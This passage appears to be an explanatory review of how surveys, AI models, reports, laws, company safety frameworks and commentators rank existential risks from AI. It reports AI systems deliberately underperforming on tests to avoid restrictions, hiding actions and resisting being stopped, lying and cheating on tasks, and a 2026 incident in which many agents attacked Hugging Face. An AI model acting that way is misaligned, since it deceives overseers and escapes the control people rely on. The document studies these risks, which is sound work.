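| AI race | 10% |
| Organizational failures | 1% |
| Malicious use | Almost 0% |

The models' answers look much more one-sided than the specialists', but each model had to pick a single cause, which exaggerates agreement. A specialist who gave misaligned AI 50% and split the rest among several other causes would also have picked misaligned AI if limited to one.

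The definitions may also have favored rogue AI. Kauk's prompt described it as the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans", which is broad enough to cover almost any takeover by advanced AI. The AI race category covered companies and armies that hand control to AI under competitive pressure, so it combined gradual disempowerment with automated warfare. Kauk first asked the models for the "primary cause" and then told them to choose the most important "driver", so it was unclear whether they should blame a misaligned system or the race that produced it.

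### What the models' answers are evidence of

Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or similar sources, and the rest may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. The models' training data probably overlaps, and developers' later training may have pushed their answers closer together, so their agreement probably adds little evidence that they are right.

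Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, which is also consistent with this explanation, though the maximum setting raised the upper end of their ranges by 2.7 percentage points. A model that was working out the risk for itself might change its estimate more often, but it could also reason at length and arrive at the same number.

The typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect a better grasp of the arguments, or they may have retained more of what worried people have written. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. If greater capability alone raised estimates, we might expect newer models' estimates to be higher too.

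Kauk also considers whether models are starting to understand their own abilities, for which there is some early but unreliable evidence. Even perfect self-knowledge would not be enough to predict how later systems will behave or whether people will manage to stop them. A better test would be to train models without any published risk estimates and see whether they still gave estimates of about 10%. Researchers could also ask models to divide 100% among the causes, and vary the wording and language of the question.

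The study is much better evidence about what people hear when they ask a chatbot about AI risk. They will usually get an answer near 10% and a warning about rogue AI, which may lead them to think that human experts agree.

### Where leaders in the field want more effort

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

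The organizers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each threat, not which threat was most likely. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), this threat scored an average of 0.78, compared with −0.14 for a takeover by misaligned AI. The negative score came almost entirely from people who thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned toward more work on misaligned AI.

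The respondents may have given these scores because they saw a human takeover as the more neglected threat, not the more likely one. One said the answers were mainly about neglect, and another wanted less effort on AI-assisted bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and government policy were among the leading choices, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These choices, too, reflect judgments about where extra money or people would help, so they don't mean respondents thought the technical problems were nearly solved.

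### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

Groups that are more involved with AI risk tend to give higher estimates, as this table shows. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because the questions and dates differ.

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Safety and governance specialists, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | About 10% |
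| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard book event, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, if its development is largely unimpeded | In the 40–60% range |

Differences like these could arise without anyone changing their mind if people who see more risk are more likely to go into AI safety. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 900 put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. If 1% of the first group and half of the second take jobs in AI safety, the field will have nine people who say 2% and 50 who say 30%. The median would then be 30% in AI safety but 2% among all 1,000 researchers.

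The specialists may still be right, since good arguments may be what drew them to the field. Selection can also lower estimates. People who think AI is very dangerous may avoid careers in building it, which would make AI researchers as a group look less worried.

The Harvard audience is an extreme case. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he also co-wrote, reports survey answers from 89 people who responded both before and after the event.

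*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* links some of the disagreement among AI experts to how well they know AI safety ideas. In the Harvard audience, however, people who knew little about the subject were about as worried before the talk as those who knew a lot. Both groups were interested in attending a talk with that title. Before it began, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who had answered the same question in 2024.

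After the event, the audience's median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The arguments may have persuaded the newcomers, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

The choice of respondents can affect which threat ranks first as well as the size of the estimate. Astral Codex Ten reports that, in the 2020 survey, people who worked on government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical jobs were more concerned about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The difference was only about 10% versus 15%, but the medians for the five scenarios were at most 2.5 points apart, so inviting more policy researchers could have changed the order.

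## The lists in government reports, laws and company policies

Governments and AI companies usually list threats so that people know what to study, test or prevent. Most of the lists include biological weapons, cyberattacks and some form of losing control of AI. None of them has a main category for a small group seizing power or for people gradually losing their influence, although a few documents mention power concentration in passing.

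The gap comes largely from what each list is for, and from a preference for dangers that a developer can look for in a single AI model. It doesn't mean these institutions have studied the two threats and found them small.

### Eight risks in the International AI Safety Report

World leaders at a 2023 summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific review of advanced AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of that review. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The writers controlled the content and made no policy recommendations.

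They describe eight risks in three categories. The last column of the table summarizes the evidence they found, which ends just before December 2025.

| Category | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Many documented cases, but little data on how common or severe they are |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Works in experiments; real use documented but not widespread |
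| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI; unclear whether it helps attackers or defenders more |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level instructions; unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials still stops attackers |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable AI | Many documented failures |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Early signs in laboratory tests |
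| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs | No effect on overall employment; some decline for young workers in exposed occupations |
| Systemic risks | Loss of human autonomy | Early studies of individuals, with little long-term data |

Bengio and colleagues don't rank the eight risks, but they say the evidence for them is uneven. Data on harms such as fake media is solid, while evidence for harms that depend on future AI comes much more from theory and laboratory studies. Strong evidence for a risk therefore doesn't mean it is especially dangerous. Loss of control is poorly documented, but some experts think it could end humanity, which fraud, though well documented, could hardly do.

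The report's first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, but the second leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI, where uncertainty is greatest and a careful review may help most. A foreword by an Indian minister mentions concentration of power as one of the report's subjects, but none of the eight sections on risks is about it.

Competition between developers isn't one of the eight risks either. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an obstacle to managing risk, whereas the Delphi panel rated it among the five most severe risks.

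### What the report says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control if regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction. Others find this implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The report gives three conditions for such a scenario:

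- AI systems have the abilities they need, such as hiding their actions, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop them.
- They tend to use those abilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have, or can get, enough access to do serious damage, for example in power grids or cloud computing.

This helps identify what two experts disagree about. For example, they may expect future AI to have the same abilities, but only one may expect companies to let it run a power grid.

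The harmful tendency can come from misalignment or from deliberate instruction. Somebody might tell an AI system to escape human control out of malice, or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues add that some users may become so attached to AI systems that they want to free them from restrictions. Such cases would be both misuse and loss of control, which most lists treat separately.

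The report, published in February 2026, assessed that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause such scenarios. Agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Part of this assessment was soon out of date. A few months later, hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together in an attack on Hugging Face.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, cited such incidents in September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. These incidents are good evidence that the first condition is closer to being met than the report suggested, though people did regain control.

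### Where the report stops short of gradual disempowerment

The section on loss of control covers only what Bengio and colleagues call "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. In "passive" loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they no longer have much influence over those decisions. This is close to gradual disempowerment. The report covers it only partly, in the section on human autonomy.

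Most of the evidence in that section is about individuals. In one study, doctors' ability to detect tumors without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they began working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Such habits could matter a great deal if they spread to the people who supervise AI in hospitals, banks and ministries. Some researchers argue that worse decision-making could leave people less able to oversee AI and weaken institutions over time. Bengio and colleagues call these wider effects "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them. Researchers have measured a 6% drop in doctors' skill, but this falls far short of showing that humanity will permanently lose its influence.

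A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader task. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas the panel covered in July 2026, including the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and individual autonomy. These are subjects to study, not threats ranked by danger, but the panel's remit lets it examine a slow loss of power without first turning it into a test for AI models.

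### The EU's four systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act gives extra duties to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers them a way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- AI helps people to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- People lose control of AI.
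- AI makes cyberattacks easier or more powerful.
- AI manipulates people in harmful ways.

The code sets no minimum death toll or financial loss for a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" differently, for harm that results from the widespread use of AI across society. Cyberattacks are therefore a systemic risk only in the EU code, and job losses only in their report.

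Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An early draft of the list included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, which the final list omits. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, writes that the drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk.

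The final code mentions power concentration as an example of a further risk that companies may identify, a much weaker position than that of the four risks they must always assess. A company would first have to decide that its own model posed such a risk, and the danger may depend less on what the model can do than on who controls it. The safety chapter also applies only to companies that provide models, not to governments or armies that use them.

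### California's threshold of 50 people

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the bill as an attempt to turn earlier expert recommendations into law.

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

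- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder, without meaningful human oversight
- evade its developer's control.

Fifty deaths is far below the thresholds in the expert studies. The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times as high, and a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as high. A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to prevent disasters, because an accident that kills 60 people may be a warning of something worse.

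The definition is narrow in other ways. Millions of separate frauds using AI could cost many billions of dollars in total without any one coming near SB 53's threshold. The definition also seems to leave out a cyberattack in which human hackers direct the AI at every step, even though it covers AI that helps people make a pathogen.

The requirement for deaths, injuries or property damage matters most for existential risk, because a group that used AI to take permanent control of a country without bloodshed might cause none of them. Goodwin also notes that the definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If that government used AI to expand its surveillance gradually, acting legally at each step, the result would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

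### What three AI companies track

The leading AI companies publish policies on which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that most describe such abilities. The table below compares three of these policies.

| Threat | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
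|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Main category | Main category | Main category, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | Main category | No separate category | Main category |
| AI research by AI | Main category | Part of a category for automated research in important fields | Main category |
| Misalignment | Only as related research topics, such as AI that undermines safeguards | Covered as sabotage by AI systems | Covered together with AI research |
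| Manipulation | Left to other policies | No separate category | Main category |
| Power concentration | No separate category | Mentioned indirectly, as disruption to the global balance of power | No separate category |

The columns refer to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and the table gives the categories that version 3.0 introduced. OpenAI's list may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

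OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This is far above California's threshold but far below extinction. All three companies could prevent every disaster on their lists and still leave some existential threats unaddressed.

AI research by AI is on all three lists, although automating research harms nobody directly. The worry is that AI that speeds up its own development could gain other dangerous abilities before people have time to prepare. It could also extend a leading company's advantage, so it adds to the risk of power concentration as well as misalignment. Companies can measure it fairly easily because they run the research themselves, which may help explain why it is on their lists when power concentration is not.

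The lists differ most on misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about version 2, points out that cyber ability is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. An untrustworthy model that is good at research, for example, could avoid triggering them. Tying the safeguards to cyber ability makes some sense, because a misaligned system that can't break into computers has fewer ways to escape, but one that people trust with important work may not need to break into anything.

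A company may still act on a threat that is missing from its list. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber category, yet in April 2026 the company limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. A company's list covers only some of the threats it worries about, the ones it has promised in advance to look for.

### AI among all global risks

These lists cover only AI. The World Economic Forum, which organizes the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, compares AI with other risks, such as war and climate change, in its *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum asked about 1,300 people in business, government, universities, international organizations and civil society to rate the severity of 33 global risks.

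| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful effects of AI | 30 | 5 |

No other risk rose as much between the two periods. The respondents seem to expect AI to cause little global harm at first and a great deal later. Over the ten-year period, only extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and false information ranked higher.

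The low rank over two years is weak evidence against specialists' worries about AI. Most of the respondents don't work on AI, and they answered in August and September 2025, before the incidents of 2026. The survey also split AI's effects among several entries. Someone who feared AI-made propaganda could rate misinformation highly, and someone who feared hacking could choose cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth over two years.

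The Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant share of the world's population, economy or natural resources. Its entry for AI covers everything from lost jobs to the end of humanity, so AI's fifth place in the ten-year ranking can't show how much of the respondents' concern is about extinction.

### Why the lists favor threats that fit a test

OpenAI is unusually clear about how it chooses which abilities to count as dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an ability counts only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

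Gradual disempowerment might meet four of the criteria. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible path to it, it would be severe, it depends on new technology, and it might be irreversible. But like a coup, it would fail the measurability criterion, because we can learn little about either by testing a single model.

Companies have good reason to insist on measurement, because their policies are sets of promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that", and somebody has to be able to tell whether the condition holds. For example, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold applies to a model that can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company tested its Astra model for this ability and concluded in September 2026 that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.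 Nobody has written a comparable threshold for society depending too much on AI.

The lists also depend on who is responsible for handling each threat. A developer can change its own model but can't repair a country's constitution, and many people wouldn't want it to try. Courts, election authorities and competition regulators already exist to limit political and economic power. Legislators need definitions that a court can apply, which favors a single incident with a countable number of victims over a process that takes thirty years.

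Bengio and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and these can be hard to remove. A list of every imaginable danger could also require so many tests that a company's safety staff would do none of them well.

### The case for listing threats that are hard to test

The main objection is that how easily a threat can be measured has little to do with how dangerous it is. A company that lists only what it can measure will leave out threats that nobody understands yet, however bad they might be. According to Xinhua, the UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The warning applies especially to gradual disempowerment, because people might no longer have the power to act once they had the evidence.

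Bengio and colleagues point out that companies also have less incentive to prevent harm that is slow and hard to trace. This gives governments a reason to pay extra attention to such threats, which company lists leave out. Power concentration raises a further conflict of interest, because a company that took it seriously would have to count its own success as a possible danger.

Tests are also less reliable than the lists might suggest. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which training language models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, with mistakes such as unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their scores on standard tests. Some models also do worse on tests on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for this in its assessment of weapons risks.

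Whether companies can measure a threat also depends on whether they try to, as manipulation shows. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a main category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 announcement of version 2, moved it to other policies, such as the company's rules against using its products for political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind, which has similar technology, made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its own list. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google had developed new tests for manipulation, including some with human participants.

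Power concentration could partly follow a similar path. Besides testing whether a model refuses to help with a coup, companies could check whether somebody had secretly trained it to be loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. Governments would have to collect most of that data, because companies can't get it by testing models.

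A company can also list a risk without setting a strict threshold for it. OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", which it studies but has not yet made firm promises about. These include AI that hides its abilities in tests and AI that copies itself. Power concentration and gradual disempowerment could be on such a list today, since listing them would only require someone to work on how to measure them.

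The institutions' reasons are strong grounds for deciding which models need extra safeguards before release, but a much weaker guide to how humanity might permanently lose control of its future.

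## How commentators rank the threats, and why they disagree

Unlike governments and companies, which need threats they can define or measure, individual writers can rank any threat they like, and their top choices differ widely. Some rank a takeover by misaligned AI far above everything else. Others fear dictators more than terrorists, or think inequality and surveillance deserve more attention than an AI takeover.

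These writers mostly know the same evidence. They disagree largely because they make different predictions about how quickly AI's abilities will turn into power, whether defenses will keep pace with attacks, and whether AI will fail in small ways before it fails in a way nobody can undo. Some also rank the threats by a different measure, such as where an extra worker would do the most good.

### Misaligned superintelligence first

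Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares hold the starkest view. The central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*). In *The problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

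*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains the reasoning behind MIRI's position. A modern AI system's behavior comes from training, which adjusts as many as trillions of numbers inside the system, rather than from line-by-line programming. Nobody knows how to adjust those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers also can't yet stop models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so advanced that people couldn't recover from a failure.

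They rank economic collapse, war, engineered pathogens and extreme concentration of power lower because "humanity can probably survive them". That reasoning doesn't fit power concentration well, since people could survive under a permanent dictatorship and still have lost control of their future. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban large training runs and monitor AI chips worldwide, which could even contribute to that danger. They admit that this creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates more.

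*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for people to live well could kill everyone. But it criticizes the book for leaving its other assumptions undefended. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds the case incomplete. If an argument has four steps and each is 97% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is about 89% likely, so rating the conclusion above 90% leaves very little room for doubt about the steps.

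In partial reply, *The problem* argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing its goals is no reason for optimism. But training doesn't produce goals at random, and much of the dispute is about how close they come to the intended ones.

### Loss of control and misuse together

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent computer scientists, see loss of control and misuse as connected. They and their coauthors warn that people may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and that cybercrime, social manipulation and other harms could then escalate quickly, possibly ending in extinction. *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness*, a paper mostly about another subject, quotes their warning.

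Scher and colleagues report that in 2023 Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". This figure isn't directly comparable with MIRI's 90% estimate, which is for extinction.

People who hold this view don't have to decide which of the two threats is real, since one event can involve both. The view is less helpful for deciding how to spend a limited budget, because a safeguard against one threat may do little about the other.

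### Dictators before terrorists

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in a data center around 2027, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as other people. He thinks a national security adviser should worry about five things: what the newcomers want, terrorists using them, a dictator or company using them to seize power, economic disruption, and the side effects of such rapid change.

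Amodei doesn't rank all five, but he thinks a seizure of power is probably substantially more worrying than destruction by individuals or small groups. Like those who warn of AI-enabled coups, he points out that today's autocrats depend on people who may refuse their orders. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential culprit, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He deserves credit for including his own industry, but he has an interest in this ranking, because the first remedy he proposes, refusing to sell AI chips to China, would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

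Amodei fears biological weapons more than any other destructive use of AI. Someone skilled enough to make a dangerous virus now usually has a good career and little wish to kill millions of people. AI could give the same skill to an angry loner. He takes seriously the objection that such people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, or may not want to infect themselves. He still sees a serious risk of an attack over several years, with perhaps millions of deaths, though he doesn't expect one as soon as it becomes possible.

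Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. Amodei also discusses "mirror life", a biological danger that might be existential. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, so existing enzymes might not be able to break it down. In the worst case, it could crowd out all other life. Scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei worries that AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

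Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He thinks people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text instead of pursuing one narrow goal. He still has some worries, because strange personalities can be dangerous too. For example, an AI system might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He calls misalignment a real risk but gives no probability for it in his essay.

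### Where one more person would help most

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, ranks problems by how much good people could do by working on them. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* ranks the challenges of advanced AI first among the world's problems because of their scale, urgency, and the promising but neglected opportunities to address them. The organization estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important of these challenges, far fewer than work on climate change.

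This kind of ranking can differ from a ranking by danger. Suppose threat A carries a 4% risk and has 10,000 people working on it, while threat B carries a 1% risk and has 100. If doubling the workforce on either threat would cut its risk by a tenth, 10,000 more people would reduce A's risk by 0.4 percentage points, and 100 more would reduce B's by 0.1 points. Each new person would therefore reduce risk 25 times as much by working on B, although A is four times as dangerous.

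The hardest factor to estimate is how much extra work would help, usually called tractability. Nobody knows whether doubling the number of alignment researchers would cut the risk by a tenth, by half or hardly at all. The ranking can also change even if the danger doesn't, because a problem becomes less neglected as people start working on it.

80,000 Hours counts both losing control to AI and a small group using AI to dominate everyone else among the existential risks. It expects widespread automation to make several threats worse. An AI system that already does important work in the economy could more easily gather the resources to disempower people, and automated research might produce new weapons faster than people could develop protection against them. Preventing widespread automation wouldn't remove every threat, because terrorists could still misuse AI that was good only at biology.

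### Ordinary social harms first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rank the social effects of AI first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They think that if AI follows that pattern, dangers such as inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic ones.

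They add that these social harms are unlikely to be existential. So they are ranking what deserves attention in the future they expect, not claiming that inequality is more likely than misaligned AI to end humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, more observation can't reveal whether a nuclear war will happen. A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily small, and it can be worth investigating, as the asteroid was.

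They also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from. That is a reasonable objection to MIRI's 90% estimate, but it applies equally to estimates near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse more seriously, but would rather strengthen the targets than restrict AI. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for other signs of fraud. They expect market pressure and regulation to limit accidents, as with self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done better than more aggressive rivals. They concede that these pressures worked poorly for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Gradual disempowerment would probably be even harder to trace to one product.

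### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Other critics say that warnings about extinction are harmful. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in an April 2024 interview that AI was very unlikely to escape control and destroy humanity, and that the idea "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature similarly said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in a reply, *Big bang, low bar*). These critics give priority to existing problems such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy.

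Mitchell claims that the danger is small and, separately, that talking about it does harm. Evidence for the second claim wouldn't support the first, because warnings about a real danger could still draw attention away from other problems.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. According to the argument, talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. These effects supposedly draw attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of this, and point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

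That example is weaker now because California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, in 2025, but passing it doesn't show that legislators neglected present harms. The paper's authors aren't all neutral, since one works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated different effects of AI.

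Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't make them rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first experiment, that rating rose by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the earlier one may have been due to chance.

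The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a government that spends more on one problem may have less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

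The second edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped subjects such as bias and privacy, which is the kind of narrowing critics fear, but the UN's scientific panel has a broader remit. To test the distraction argument properly, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and laws over several years.

Work on present and future harms can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics could make other existential risks worse. If so, protecting people from disinformation now might make a later catastrophe less likely. The overlap is only partial. Removing biased examples from a model's training data, for instance, may do little to stop a more advanced system from seeking power.

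### Three predictions behind the rankings

The table compares three predictions from the writers who disagree most about misaligned AI.

| Question | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI's abilities turn into power? | Possibly within months or a few years, once AI automates AI research | Probably within a few years; slow adoption only buys time | Over decades, because organizations change slowly |
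| Will defenses keep pace? | Against superintelligence, the only acceptable protection is not to build it yet | Perhaps for cyberattacks, but probably not for biological attacks | Often, if governments invest in them |
| Will early failures give warning? | Some will, but the hardest problems will appear too late | Some will, but AI may hide others during tests | Yes, because unreliable systems will fail before people trust them with important decisions |

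History supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly. Electric power took about 40 years to produce large gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of total working hours. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but expects new companies to replace the slow ones.

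Slow adoption protects people from some threats more than others. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but is more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case about misuse never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company first. A misaligned agent may not have to wait for adoption either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need anyone there to adopt them. Slow adoption is therefore most reassuring about gradual disempowerment, which requires institutions to replace people with AI.

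Kapoor and Narayanan base their hope for cyber defense on tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools mainly helped defenders, even though anyone could download them. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk today. Amodei also has some hope for cyber defense. He is more pessimistic about biology because a pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment.

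Amodei, Kapoor and Narayanan all want companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. This supports his pessimism, at least for now, because defenses can't stop an attack until they are in place. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done too little. They disagree with him more about how far to rely on biological defenses than about which ones would work.

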